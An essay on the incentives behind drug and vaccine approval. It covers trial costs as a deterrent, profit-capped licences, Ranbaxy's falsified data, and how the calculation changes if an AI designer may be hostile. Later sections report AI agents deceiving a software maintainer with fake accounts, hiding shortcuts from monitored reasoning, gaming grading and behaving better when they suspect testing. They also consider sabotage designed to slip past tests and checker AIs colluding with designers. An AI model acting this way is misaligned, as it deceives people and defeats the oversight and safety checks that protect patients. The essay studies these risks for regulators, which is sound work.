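The makers of the Cutter vaccine and Dengvaxia wanted their products to work, but a company can also profit from a product that doesn't work if the regulator approves it. The company usually knows more about its product than the regulator does, and it chooses what to test. Approval is a game as well as a measurement, because companies change what they submit when the regulator changes its standard.

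*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. A trial costs $10 million, and 5% of useless drugs and 80% of effective ones pass it. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is useless would lose $5 million on average by testing it, so only companies with effective drugs apply. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company would gain $40 million on average. If there are 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs will then be useless, even though the trial is as accurate as before.

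### The cost of a trial as a deterrent

Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, works out how strict a regulator must be to keep useless products away. Let C be the cost of the trial, R the value of approval to the company (its revenue minus the cost of making and selling the product) and α the chance that a useless product passes. The company pays C whatever happens and receives R only if the product passes, so its average profit from testing a useless product is

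α·R − C

If a regulator keeps the false-approval rate α below C/R, a company can expect to lose money by testing a product it knows is useless.

If a trial costs $50 million and approval is worth $1 billion, the false-approval rate must be below 5% to make the trial unprofitable on average for a company with a useless product. At 4%, the company would spend $50 million for an average return of $40 million. If approval is worth $10 billion, the limit falls to 0.5%, and a 4% rate would give the company an average return of $400 million. When the rate is below the limit, repeating the trial until the product passes doesn't help the company, because it loses money on average each time.

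This gives regulators a reason to limit false approvals even if they don't know how many bad products companies might submit. If companies submitted products regardless of their chances of approval, a regulator preparing for the worst case would have to refuse everything, since any usable test sometimes passes a bad product. Once companies with bad products stay away, the regulator can safely approve the products that pass. A false approval rate far below C/R would reject more good products without deterring any more companies.

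The argument is strongest if bad products are plentiful. In an earlier draft, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, Tetenov (2014) argues that they are, because anyone can think up thousands of worthless proposals. A regulator who thinks good products are fairly common should be somewhat more lenient and accept that a few slightly bad ones will get through. But it is hard to know how common good products are, because nobody sees the ones that are never submitted because of the existing standard.

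In a 2017 lecture, *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, Tetenov estimated the limit for real drugs by dividing an average phase 3 cost of $119.2 million by an average value of $802 million, which gives 14.9%. The $802 million is what companies spent on research for each approved drug. Tetenov used it in place of profits because an earlier study had found the two roughly equal. Drugs in the top tenth by sales earn 5.5 times the average, so their limit is 2.7%.

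Bates and colleagues assume a lower cost of $50 million, since a company bluffing about its drug would choose a small, cheap trial. They simplify the FDA's practice into three standards. The last column below shows $50 million divided by the chance of passing.

| Standard | Chance that a useless drug passes | Value of approval above which testing it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Success in two trials | 0.0625% | $80 billion |
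| One trial with strong results | 0.5% | $10 billion |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.94% | About $1 billion |

The loosest standard is unusual, but the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm after one trial succeeded and another failed. Bates and colleagues also object that Bayesian decision analysis ignores these incentives. With the 27.9% threshold that Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated for pancreatic cancer, a $50 million trial of a useless drug would be profitable on average if approval were worth more than about $180 million.

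High trial costs also keep some good products from being submitted. If an effective drug has an 80% chance of passing, a $50 million trial isn't worth running unless approval is worth at least $62.5 million. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, count these unsubmitted products as errors by the regulator, and let the company choose the size of its trial. In their model, a company whose product is worse than existing ones always chooses the smallest trial allowed. A minimum trial size therefore makes it more expensive to seek approval for an inferior product, and also provides more safety data.

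A company may also get several chances to pass while paying for only one trial. If a trial measures ten independent outcomes, each with a 5% threshold, a useless product has a 40% chance of passing on at least one. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, conclude that the regulator should tighten the threshold more when extra outcomes add less to the trial's cost, and need not tighten it at all when costs rise in proportion to the number of outcomes.

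### Letting the evidence limit the reward

The regulator has to know R to use Tetenov's limit, but the company has a much better idea of R than the regulator does. Bates and colleagues propose letting the company choose from a menu of licences, each of which caps its profit at an amount that depends on the trial results. The regulator accepts any licence that would be worth no more than C, on average, to a company with a useless product.

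For a $50 million trial, the company could choose either a licence to earn $1 billion if its product passes a test with a 5% false-approval rate, or a licence to earn $10 billion if it passes a test with a 0.5% rate. Either licence is worth an average of $50 million to a company with a useless product, just enough to cover the trial. A company with a good product will choose the stricter test if its market is large and the easier one if its market is small, so the regulator doesn't need to know R.

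Dividing the value of such a licence by C gives an e-value, a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the product is useless. Bates and colleagues prove that a menu gives the regulator the best worst-case result if and only if every licence on it has this form. The FDA cannot cap profits, but in a pandemic governments buy most of the vaccines and could make larger orders depend on stronger evidence.

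*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the method to evidence that arrives gradually, as when a product receives an early authorization and later full approval. A useless product's accumulated e-value has at most a 1/a chance of ever reaching a level a, however often the company looks at the data. A reward of r at that level is therefore worth at most r/a on average. To deter useless products, the regulator has to keep the sum of r/a over all the rewards at or below C.

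Suppose again that the trial costs $50 million. If the company can earn $400 million from emergency sales once the e-value reaches 20, a useless product could earn up to $20 million on average from those sales. The remaining $30 million of the trial's cost allows another $6 billion in earnings at an e-value of 200 without making a bluff profitable on average. But if the company could earn the $6 billion at an e-value of 20, a useless product might be worth as much as $300 million on average. Early authorization is therefore less likely to attract bluffers if most of the profit depends on later evidence.

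### When the applicant decides how long to test

In *Research and the Approval Process*, Henry and Ottaviani (2019) study a company that can stop collecting evidence at any time. The company and the regulator begin with the same beliefs about the drug, and both see the results as they arrive. The company pays for the research, gives up if the results are bad enough, and applies for approval if they are good enough.

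If the company can apply only once, and the regulator must then approve or refuse, the company stops testing as soon as the evidence is just strong enough for the regulator to prefer approval. If the regulator can keep asking for more evidence, it asks for more than that, because the company bears the cost. The company expects this and abandons drugs sooner when early results disappoint, so patients lose some good drugs.

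The regulator can do better by announcing a standard before the research begins and keeping to it. The best standard is stricter than the break-even point but more lenient than what the regulator would later be tempted to demand. It makes companies more willing to continue after disappointing results, and both sides gain. The FDA published its two-month follow-up rule for COVID-19 vaccines only after the large trials had begun. By then, Pfizer and Moderna had invested too much to give up, but a company that expects late changes may invest less next time.

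Henry and Ottaviani find an exception when the drug's price is high and the regulator also considers the cost of research. The regulator may then do best to commit to a tougher standard than it would otherwise apply, to discourage trials of unpromising drugs. This could apply to a pandemic vaccine with an enormous market, since weak candidates would compete with strong ones for volunteers and laboratories.

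They also find that when research or delay is costly enough, society does better if the company can make a single take-it-or-leave-it application than if a regulator concerned only with patients sets the standard. This result seems to support the FDA's critics, especially in a pandemic, but it counts company profits as a benefit to society and assumes that the company has no inside knowledge at the start and reports its results truthfully.

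### What changes in a pandemic

In Tetenov's model, the cost of trials deters companies from testing useless products, but a pandemic tends to weaken this deterrent. Approval is worth more because whole countries want the product, and false approvals become more likely if the regulator accepts weaker evidence of benefit. Public funding also lowers the company's trial costs. If the government pays 90% of a $50 million trial, the company risks only $5 million. If approval is worth $1 billion, the regulator would then have to keep the false-approval rate below 0.5%, instead of 5%, to deter useless products. If the government pays for the whole trial, any chance of approval makes a useless product worth testing.

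Purchase guarantees also weaken the deterrent. A promise to buy the product after approval raises R, and promising to buy it whatever the trial finds is worse, because the company can then profit even if the trial fails.

Public funding may still be worthwhile, because it speeds up trials and pays to test good products that companies could not afford to test themselves. In a severe pandemic, a few weeks' delay does far more harm than wasting the cost of a trial. But the government then has to do more of the screening itself, for example by examining early results before it pays.

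It can also pay the subsidy only if the product wins approval, an option that Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) consider in *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments*. In the $1 billion example, refunding the whole $50 million on approval would lower the limit only from 5% to 4.8%, because a company with a useless product would still usually lose its money. Using data on antibiotics, they simulated trials that proceed in stages with this kind of subsidy and found that social benefit could be more than 35% higher than with standard trials. However, a small company may be unable to pay for the trial up front.

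Investment in manufacturing can restore some of the deterrent. Pfizer, for example, risked about $950 million on manufacturing in 2020. If a useless vaccine had a 2.5% chance of passing, approval would have to be worth $38 billion to justify that investment. This figure overstates the deterrent because a company can reuse some of the equipment for other products.

Liability and reputation also help. Tetenov's model covers a single application, so the company has no future business to lose. Suppose that a useless product has a 50% chance of being exposed after approval, and that exposure would cost the company $1.8 billion in lawsuits and lost business. Approval is then worth $100 million on average to the company, rather than $1 billion. Even if the company pays only $5 million for the trial, the limit returns to 5%.

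A large manufacturer could lose that much, but a start-up with one product would go bankrupt first. Henry and Ottaviani also note that drug companies are largely protected from liability unless they misrepresented the evidence. If a government promises them further protection in an emergency, it removes more of the deterrent.

### Falsified data at Ranbaxy

These models assume that the trial data are genuine, but some companies have lied, and a company can mislead a regulator even with genuine data. In the experiment reported in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, participants playing researchers used private information to select favourable samples, as theory predicted, and always benefited from being able to do so.

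In May 2013 the American subsidiary of Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, pleaded guilty to seven felonies. According to Courthouse News, four were for knowingly making material false statements to the FDA and three for breaking drug-safety law. The company admitted selling adulterated versions of an acne drug, an antibiotic and a drug for epilepsy and nerve pain. NDTV reports that the government had been investigating it for falsifying data as well as for its manufacturing practices.

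Ranbaxy also admitted that its testing records were incomplete and that it had failed to report drugs that broke down too quickly. It kept distributing the acne drug for 13 months after the drug failed a stability test, according to *Ranbaxy to Pay $500 Million for cGMP Violations*, a summary of the Justice Department's announcement.

Ranbaxy's settlement cost $500 million, including a $150 million criminal fine and forfeiture and $350 million for civil claims, according to HHS OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013). If a company expected to make an extra $100 million by hiding such problems, and to keep the money even if caught, a $500 million penalty would deter it only if the chance of getting caught was above 20%. The penalty may also come too late to affect the people responsible. Skadden's *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges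 Through Record Settlement* (2013) reports that Ranbaxy's parent company said the conduct had occurred several years earlier and that its current managers had cooperated with the investigation.

The Ranbaxy case shows what dishonesty for profit can look like. The company gained by continuing to sell its acne drug, but it had no reason to want the drug to break down, and harm to patients would have been bad for business. Ranbaxy's offences concerned the manufacture of copies of existing drugs, so the case doesn't show how often companies falsify trials of new ones.

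### A designer that wants the harm

The cost of a trial deters an applicant who wants money, and penalties deter one who would lose by getting caught. Neither is much use against a designer that wants the harm itself. To deter a designer that places value B on the harm, the regulator has to keep the false-approval rate below C/(R + B). When B is very large, no practical trial can achieve this. A government planning a biological attack, or an AI system with hostile aims, might consider $50 million a small price, or let an honest company pay it. Later punishment may not matter to a designer that has already done what it wanted.

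Tetenov's 2014 draft assumes that the applicant gains at least as much from a better product as from a worse one. A hostile designer may instead value the most harmful product most. The models also rely on bad products passing only by luck. A hostile designer could make a vaccine that protects people from the disease but injures them years later. Such a vaccine would pass an efficacy trial about as often as a good one, so a stricter test of efficacy would not keep it out.

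## Evidence on AI systems as designers of vaccines and drugs

A designer can sabotage a product only if it controls enough of the design. In laboratory experiments, general-purpose AI systems now control much of it, and can plan a protein-design project, run the software and produce a ranked list of candidates. AI had less control over the vaccine that news reports called the first AI-designed one to reach human trials, because researchers made most of the important choices.

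### The Cambridge coronavirus vaccine

In June 2026, researchers from Cambridge and Southampton published the first human trial of pEVAC-PS, a vaccine against the sarbecoviruses. This group includes the viruses that cause SARS and COVID-19, and related bat viruses that might infect people. An ordinary COVID-19 vaccine exposes the immune system to a protein from one strain, whereas pEVAC-PS carries DNA instructions for an artificial protein, its antigen, that combines features common to the whole group.

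According to the University of Southampton's *Southampton helps trial new ‘universal vaccine’ technology* (2026), the team designed the antigen with machine learning, and the trial was the first in people of a vaccine whose active component came entirely from computer simulations. In Gavi's *World’s first AI‑designed vaccine explained*, the immunologist Neil Mabbott credits the design entirely to AI.

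The scientific paper on the design, *A computationally designed antigen eliciting broad humoral responses against SARS-CoV-2* (Vishwanath, Carnell and colleagues, 2023), describes something more modest. It explains how the Cambridge group made an antigen called T2_17. The trial vaccine almost certainly contains this antigen, since the group manufactured a batch of it ahead of human trials and used the same DNA carrier and needle-free device as in the trial. In June 2020 the researchers collected the spike-protein sequences of all known sarbecoviruses and built a family tree from the part of the spike that attaches to human cells. Software that models evolution then calculated a sequence as close as possible to every virus on the tree.

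The researchers then edited this sequence, making versions that exactly reproduced the binding sites of three antibodies known to bind to this part of the spike. In T2_17 they also used a sugar molecule to cover one site that differs from virus to virus, so that the immune system would concentrate on sites that stay the same. They tested the versions in mice and chose T2_17 because it gave the best or second-best antibody binding against each of four viruses.

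The paper names programs for comparing sequences, modelling evolution and predicting protein stability, but no machine learning. Clinical Research News' *DIOSynVax Advances Broadly Protective Vaccine Platform with Phase 1 Proof of Concept* (2026) says that in the general method, AI finds the features that related viruses share and researchers then design the antigens. It is fair to call this vaccine "computer-designed", but not "designed entirely by AI".

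People also made the decisions in the trial. The protocol, University Hospital Southampton's *Phase I Vaccine Study of pEVAC-PS* (2021), required doctors to watch the first volunteer in each group for an hour and contact them the next day before vaccinating anyone else. The trial had a local safety committee and rules for when to halt. The investigators fixed antibody targets in advance and used them to decide which dose to try next.

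The trial enrolled 39 healthy adults aged 18 to 50 who had already had two or three doses of a COVID-19 vaccine. Each received two doses of pEVAC-PS four weeks apart, at one of four strengths. Nobody had a serious adverse event, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Universal coronavirus vaccine clears first human safety trial*. Volunteers reported 121 mild or moderate health problems that were not on the standard checklist, and the researchers judged that the vaccine might have caused 23 of them. Lutton (2026), in *Researchers test single vaccine built to prevent future coronavirus pandemics*, reports that one participant had seven severe reactions, which the researchers attributed to a COVID-19 infection in the week after vaccination.

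By the rule of three, finding no serious side effects in 39 people rules out only those that affect more than about 1 in 13.

The antibody response was weak. It did not clearly rise with the dose, and it did not clearly show the broad boost against both the SARS and COVID-19 viruses that the designers wanted. The researchers tested the two stronger doses for antibodies that block infection of cells. One group improved against the Omicron variant and the other against Delta, but neither improved against the original SARS virus. Under the first version of the protocol, the researchers would try the strongest dose only if weaker ones had missed their antibody targets, so its use also suggests that the weaker doses gave disappointing results. More encouragingly, antibodies in blood from six participants recognised parts of the spike that barely differ between these viruses, including one that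 the designers had aimed for.

These results are hard to interpret. The trial ran from December 2021 to September 2023, through several waves of infection, and some volunteers caught COVID-19 during it. The groups were small and had different vaccination histories, and no group received another vaccine for comparison. The trial did not test whether the vaccine protects anyone, although the University of Southampton announced that it "proves the effectiveness" of the new method. Jonathan Heeney, who led the scientific work and co-founded the company developing the vaccine, claimed only proof of safety, but that is still a strong claim to base on 39 people. A larger phase 2 trial comes next.

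The group designed the antigen in June 2020 and published the trial six years later. Moderna had designed its COVID-19 vaccine in two days. Since design took so little of the time in either case, faster design software would not by itself shorten the wait for approval much. The trial's chief investigator, Saul Faust, hopes instead to develop and test a broad vaccine before an outbreak starts.

### Proteins designed by general AI systems

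AI did far more of the design in a project that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published in August 2026. The aim was to make binders, small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target protein. Many medicines work by attaching to a target this way.

In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), two Claude models each tried to produce 30 binders per target. People chose the 16 targets, wrote about 16,000 words of instructions, paid for the computing and sent the finished designs to two outside laboratories. Claude did everything in between without further scientific help. It read about each target, decided which part of the surface to aim at, installed and ran published design programs, discarded weak candidates and ranked the rest.

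One target clumped in the laboratory and gave no usable measurements. Of Claude's 1,320 designs for the other 15 targets, 354 (27%) bound, and 14 of the targets had at least one binder. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) gives 10 to 15% as the typical success rate for such projects. For a protein called RBX1, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 in a recent open competition. Success rates ranged from 72 of 90 designs for one target to none of 90 for another.

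The two laboratories received the sequences in shuffled order, without being told which model had designed each one or how highly it had ranked. One of them, Adaptyv Bio, managed to produce 95% of the proteins. Because outside laboratories took the measurements, Claude could not have raised its success rate by describing its own work too favourably. But the laboratories measured binding, which does not show that a protein is safe or useful in a patient. Anthropic notes that small binders are not a standard type of drug and that finding one is only the first step. The company is now extending the work so that Claude can run drug development from beginning to end.

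OpenAI reported a similar result on 24 November 2026 in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. Its general-purpose GPT-6 models designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code, and specialised biology models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, November 2026). Anthropic's rate varied so much from target to target that the gap between 11% and 27% is poor evidence about which company's models design better.

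SecureBio, an outside evaluator, had already tested an earlier OpenAI model with the company's biological safety filters switched off. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model excelled at carrying out protein-design workflows.

### Design tools and AI agents

Claude is a very different kind of designer from the programs it ran. The model in Latent Labs' *Latent-X* (2025), for example, is a narrow design program that generates the structure and sequence of a molecule to fit a site the user chooses on a target protein. For one class of small ring-shaped molecules, more than 90% of its designs bound. Another program, ESMFold2 from Biohub (2026), predicts protein structures, and Claude used it to score candidates. There are similar tools for vaccines. *A computational method to design broad-spectrum T cell-inducing vaccines applied to Betacoronaviruses* introduces one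 called Spectravax, whose antigen produced immune responses in mice to the viruses that cause SARS, COVID-19 and MERS.

A program like this has no aims in any ordinary sense, no stake in whether the product does harm, and no awareness of a regulator. At worst, it is unreliable. In describing a specialised protein model it built, OpenAI warns that good scores in computer tests may not translate into real-world usefulness. A person could also misuse a design program or tamper with it, but then the person is the hostile designer.

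An AI agent is a general model that works towards a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions, and then reports on what it did. Anthropic describes its Claude Science system as drafting a plan, asking before it uses new resources and letting the user review or revoke its decisions. In the binder project, Claude kept a record of its choices, and the technical report lists Claude Science as its first author. An agent can therefore give a false account of its own work, and may do so because that helps it reach its goal. Calling an agent "untrustworthy" rather than just "unreliable" refers to this possibility of purposeful misreporting. A regulator can worry about such behaviour without settling the hard philosophical question of whether an agent really wants anything.

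An agent can make a false statement without being dishonest. In the other half of Anthropic's August work, Claude analysed a laboratory's measurements of a chemical sample. It first reported that four signals had disappeared after a test, a mistake a careless chemist might also make. It then checked its work and corrected the number to two.

In practice, agents and tools work together. A single narrow program generated the sequences of 86% of the binder designs that the laboratories tested. Claude influenced the designs mostly by deciding where to aim the binders, which programs to run and which results to keep. A regulator therefore learns very little from being told that "AI" designed a product. It is more useful to know whether an agent made the choices, and whether the same agent also produced the evidence for them.

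### Dishonest conduct by AI agents

The evidence on whether such agents are honest comes from outside medicine. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a cybersecurity test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute described the incident in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) and said no harm resulted.

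When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the model attacked just as often. Yet when the researchers asked it separately about such an attack, it often replied that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to real work. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", even though it had an obvious interest in playing the episode down.

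The episode shows that an agent can deceive a real person over several steps while carrying out a task. It also shows that a model's opinion of a harmful act is a poor guide to whether it will commit it, so a regulator would learn little by asking an agent whether it would ever falsify data. We can't infer from it how often an agent would deceive anyone when designing a vaccine, because the model had internet access, its cyber safeguards were off, and the work was computer security. An agent designing proteins might behave better or worse.

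Google's evidence concerns a different safeguard, which is checking what a model is doing by reading the reasoning that many models write out before they act. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally penalised a model for shortcuts that appeared in its written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the fall did not show that the model was taking fewer shortcuts. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

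This is one accidental training run, so it can't be used to estimate how often the same problem would occur in drug design. But it is a reason for regulators to give less weight to an agent's own records. A log like the one Claude kept for the binder project is useful, but training can make a log look cleaner without improving the agent's conduct. Measurements by people who don't rely on the agent's account, such as those from the two laboratories, are much stronger evidence.

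More reassuringly, Google also reported that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it to, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Both that gaming and the hidden shortcuts look like attempts to score well. They resemble the conduct of Ranbaxy, which hid faults to keep selling drugs, more than that of a designer that wants to harm patients. The attack on the software project was more aggressive, but it isn't evidence of a wish to do harm for its own sake either.

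### Why there is no measured probability of a hostile designer

There is no known case of an AI system sabotaging the design of a vaccine or drug, but this offers limited reassurance. Agents have only recently become able to run design projects, and the binders from Anthropic and OpenAI have not gone beyond laboratory tests. The two laboratories in the Anthropic project were checking whether proteins bound, and nobody was looking for deliberate faults.

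It would also be hard to recognise a case in which an AI deliberately produced designs that failed. In Anthropic's project, 966 designs failed to bind. Mythos Preview, the more capable of the two models overall, produced no binders for TNFα, a protein that triggers inflammation, while Opus 4.8 produced several. Anthropic isn't sure why. By far the most likely explanation is that the target is difficult, since several expert groups have also struggled with it. But a binding test can't establish whether a design failed because the designer wasn't trying.

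The rule of three can't be used to infer a sabotage rate below 1 in 440 from these 1,320 designs with no known sabotage. Nobody looked for sabotage, and the rule assumes that each case is independent. All of these designs came from two models, so for this purpose the project is closer to two observations than to 1,320. If one of the models had a hostile aim, the aim could affect every design it made, or none until the stakes were higher.

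Even a well-measured rate would soon be out of date, because companies replace their models every few months and the institute's replay showed that behavior can change a good deal from one Claude model to the next. A rate from a test may also be too low if models behave better when they think someone is watching, and the newer models did remark on being tested.

The probability that a narrow design tool has hostile aims is effectively zero, so a regulator should worry about errors and about the people using it. For a general agent the probability is above zero, since agents have deceived people and concealed their actions in other kinds of work. An agent seems more likely to exaggerate how well its product performs than to sabotage it, because most of the misconduct observed so far is exaggeration. The evidence is far from enough to estimate these probabilities numerically. A regulator that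 needs a number will have to choose one by judgement, then check whether a much higher or lower figure would change the decision.

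## How the calculation changes when the designer may be hostile

The break-even formula from the honest case still works when the designer may be hostile, but some of its inputs change greatly. Nobody has data on hostile designers, so the values here for their behaviour are only illustrations.

### A deadlier product and a weaker test

Under that formula, waiting is the better choice when the probability of harm, p, exceeds D / (D + s·H). Here D is the number of deaths from delay, H is the number of deaths from a harmful product, and s is the detection power of the tests. In the severe pandemic example, with D at 53,000 and H at 2,000, the threshold was about 97%.

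Suppose instead that the designer wants to kill everyone who takes the vaccine, and is able to. With 20 million recipients, H is 20 million. The Cutter polio vaccine, the worst of the real cases, caused the equivalent of about 500 deaths on that scale, but honest mistakes are a poor guide to what a designer could do on purpose. If testing has an 80% chance of revealing the harm, the break-even probability is

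53,000 / (53,000 + 16,000,000) ≈ 0.3%

The regulator should therefore wait even if it sees only a 1 in 300 chance that the vaccine is a weapon.

But a hostile designer would avoid any harm that the regulator was 80% likely to find. When the designer is honest, s depends on the product and the trial. When it is hostile, s also depends on how well the designer can predict the tests. If it chooses a harm that the tests would miss 99% of the time, s is 1% and the break-even probability becomes

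53,000 / (53,000 + 200,000) ≈ 21%

The vaccine is just as deadly as before, but the case for waiting is much weaker. If p is 1%, approving the vaccine at once leads to 200,000 expected deaths. Waiting leads to about 250,000, because the delay adds about 52,000 and the tests prevent only 2,000.

A passed test also provides little reassurance. A pass lowers the probability of harm from 1% to 0.2% when s is 80%, but only to 0.99% when s is 1%. The rule of three doesn't help either, because it bounds the rate only of harms that a trial would show.

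Henry and Ottaviani found that regulators often do better by announcing their standard in advance, but a hostile designer could use a published list of safety tests to design a vaccine whose harms the tests would miss. A regulator could still announce how much benefit a vaccine must show, while keeping some safety checks secret and varying them from product to product.

### Approve, wait or refuse

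If there is a 21% chance that a vaccine will kill everyone who takes it, the regulator shouldn't be choosing between approval and another trial. It should refuse the vaccine. To include this option, let V be the total number of deaths that a good vaccine would avert, including those during the wait. Refusal leads to (1 − p)·V expected deaths and approval leads to p·H, so approval is better than refusal when

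p < V / (V + H)

If V is 1 million and H is 20 million, that is about 4.8%. The table compares all three options, with D still at 53,000.

| Detection power of the tests (s) | Approve now if p is | Wait and test if p is | Refuse if p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Below 0.3% | 0.3% to 19% | Above 19% |
| 50% | Below 0.5% | 0.5% to 8.7% | Above 8.7% |
| 10% | Below 2.6% | 2.6% to 5.0% | Above 5.0% |
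| 1% | Below 4.8% | Never | Above 4.8% |

With s at 1%, waiting is never the best choice. Waiting can be best for some value of p only if s is greater than D / V. In this example, waiting loses 5.3% of the lives the vaccine could save, so the tests need more than a 5.3% chance of revealing the harm. This condition doesn't depend on H, so however deadly the vaccine might be, a month's delay isn't worthwhile if the tests are almost certain to miss the danger.

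The regulator's main question therefore becomes whether any available check could reveal the harm, rather than how long to wait. Doubling the length of the same trial may leave s at 1%. Tests by scientists independent of the designer, using methods it didn't know about, might raise s to 10% or 50%, though nobody has measured this.

Much of the disagreement about hostile designers may be about H and s rather than the designer's motives. Someone might accept that an AI could be hostile but doubt that it could hide anything worse than a vaccine that kills 1 recipient in 100. On that assumption, H is 200,000, and approval is better than refusal as long as p is below 83%.

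If the vaccine can harm only the people who take it, H can't exceed the number of recipients, so nobody can use this reasoning to block a vaccine just by imagining a terrible enough harm. If p is 0.01%, approval leads to 2,000 expected deaths, while refusal leads to about a million. A deadlier disease justifies a greater risk. If the disease would otherwise kill half of the 20 million recipients, the regulator should approve the vaccine rather than refuse it unless p is above one third.

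### Urgency as evidence

A hostile designer might cause a pandemic because people in an emergency are more willing to accept its products. If so, the emergency that makes a regulator want to hurry is also a reason to distrust the designer.

Suppose that, before any outbreak, the regulator thought there was a 1% chance that the designer was hostile. It also thought that a pandemic had a 20% chance of occurring within some period if the designer was hostile, and a 1% chance if it wasn't. If a pandemic then occurs, the probability of hostility is

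(0.01 × 0.20) / (0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 17%

If a hostile designer always sabotages its vaccine, p rises from 1% to 17%. With s at 1%, this rise means the regulator should refuse the vaccine instead of approving it. With s at 80%, p is just low enough for testing to be better than refusal.

The 20% figure has no data behind it. The idea that an AI might act this way comes from a story in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* summarises the story as a superintelligent AI releasing a virus because it knows people will turn to it for the cure. A study guide, SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that every patient's individual cure comes from this one AI, and that the illness later returns. People also devote all the world's AI chips to running it. The AI gains power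 because people depend on it, and no test of the cure would reveal this. Yudkowsky and Soares present the details as an illustration, so the story suggests a possible motive but can't be used to estimate the probability.

Slightly more evidence bears on the 1% figure. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who funds work on biosecurity, cites an estimate of roughly even odds that a pandemic at least as bad as COVID-19 will occur within 25 years, or about 2.7% a year. If the regulator uses this instead of 1% and leaves the 20% unchanged, the probability of hostility after a pandemic is about 7%, still above the 4.8% limit. The value of p would also fall if hostile designers sometimes supplied good vaccines, perhaps to win trust. If they did so half the time, the original 17% probability of hostility would give a p of about 8%.

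Evidence about the particular outbreak could change the result far more. If investigators traced the disease to infected farm animals and could rule out tampering, the pandemic would provide almost no evidence about the designer, and p would return to about 1%. The regulator would therefore have a reason to consider the disease's origin, which it can normally ignore when judging a vaccine. But the answer may come too late, since scientists were still disputing the origin of COVID-19 years after it appeared. The investigators would also have to work without the suspected AI's help.

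### Several products from one designer

Governments bought several COVID-19 vaccines to avoid depending on one. This works well against honest mistakes, since a fault in one company's factory need not occur in another's. Suppose a government buys five vaccines, each with a 1% chance of being harmful. If the risks are independent, the chance that all five are harmful is 1 in 10 billion. If one AI designed all five and the only danger is that it is hostile, that chance could be as high as 1%.

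Finding sabotage in one of the designer's products also reveals more about the others than finding none. Proof that the designer sabotaged one vaccine should lead the regulator to withdraw all five. But a clean result for one vaccine is only weak evidence that the others are safe, because the designer could sabotage some and leave the rest alone.

Buying from several AI companies may help less than it seems to. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in a comment on Kokotajlo (2025), *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, that even hundreds of leading companies would train their AIs with similar methods on similar data. If one company's AI turned out hostile, the others' might well be hostile too.

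The same problem makes it less effective to use one AI to check another. Suppose an honest AI checker would find the harm 80% of the time, but there is a 50% chance that whenever the designer is hostile, the checker is too and hides the harm. Detection power then falls to 40%, which is still far above the 5.3% needed to justify a month's wait. The check would fail to justify that wait only if the chance of the checker hiding the harm were above about 93%. A checker that isn't fully independent can therefore be well worth using, provided that the designer hasn't found a harm that even an honest checker would miss.

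Another possible safeguard is to limit the share of the population that receives any one product. If everyone would benefit equally, giving a vaccine to only a fifth of the population reduces both the expected harm and the expected benefit by four fifths, so a vaccine worth giving to a fifth of the population is worth giving to everyone. The limit helps only if losses grow faster than the number of people exposed.

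When a vaccine could kill a whole population, how the risk is spread probably matters as well as the expected number of deaths. Suppose a country of 300 million people gives everyone the same vaccine, with a 1% chance that it kills them all. Expected deaths are 3 million. If five independent designers each supply a fifth of the population, and each vaccine carries the same 1% risk, expected deaths are unchanged, but the chance of losing everybody falls from 1% to 1 in 10 billion. Anyone who thinks losing the whole country would be more than five times as bad as losing a fifth of it should prefer the five designers.

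The number of essential workers is one reason to think so. *The Four Pillars*, a plan for defence against engineered pandemics, cites studies suggesting that the United States needs between 12 and 45 million workers to keep power, water, hospitals and other vital services running. If a vaccine killed all of them, many people who had never taken it would die too. A government could reduce this risk by making sure no single designer supplied the vaccine for all the workers in any essential service.

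Limits also make sense when some people benefit much more than others. Suppose the oldest 4 million of the 20 million recipients account for 600,000 of the 1 million deaths that a good vaccine would prevent. Approval is better than refusal for them if p is below 13%, and for the other 16 million if p is below 2.4%. If p is 5% and no useful test is available, the regulator should offer the vaccine only to the older group.

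### Whether defensive technology would arrive

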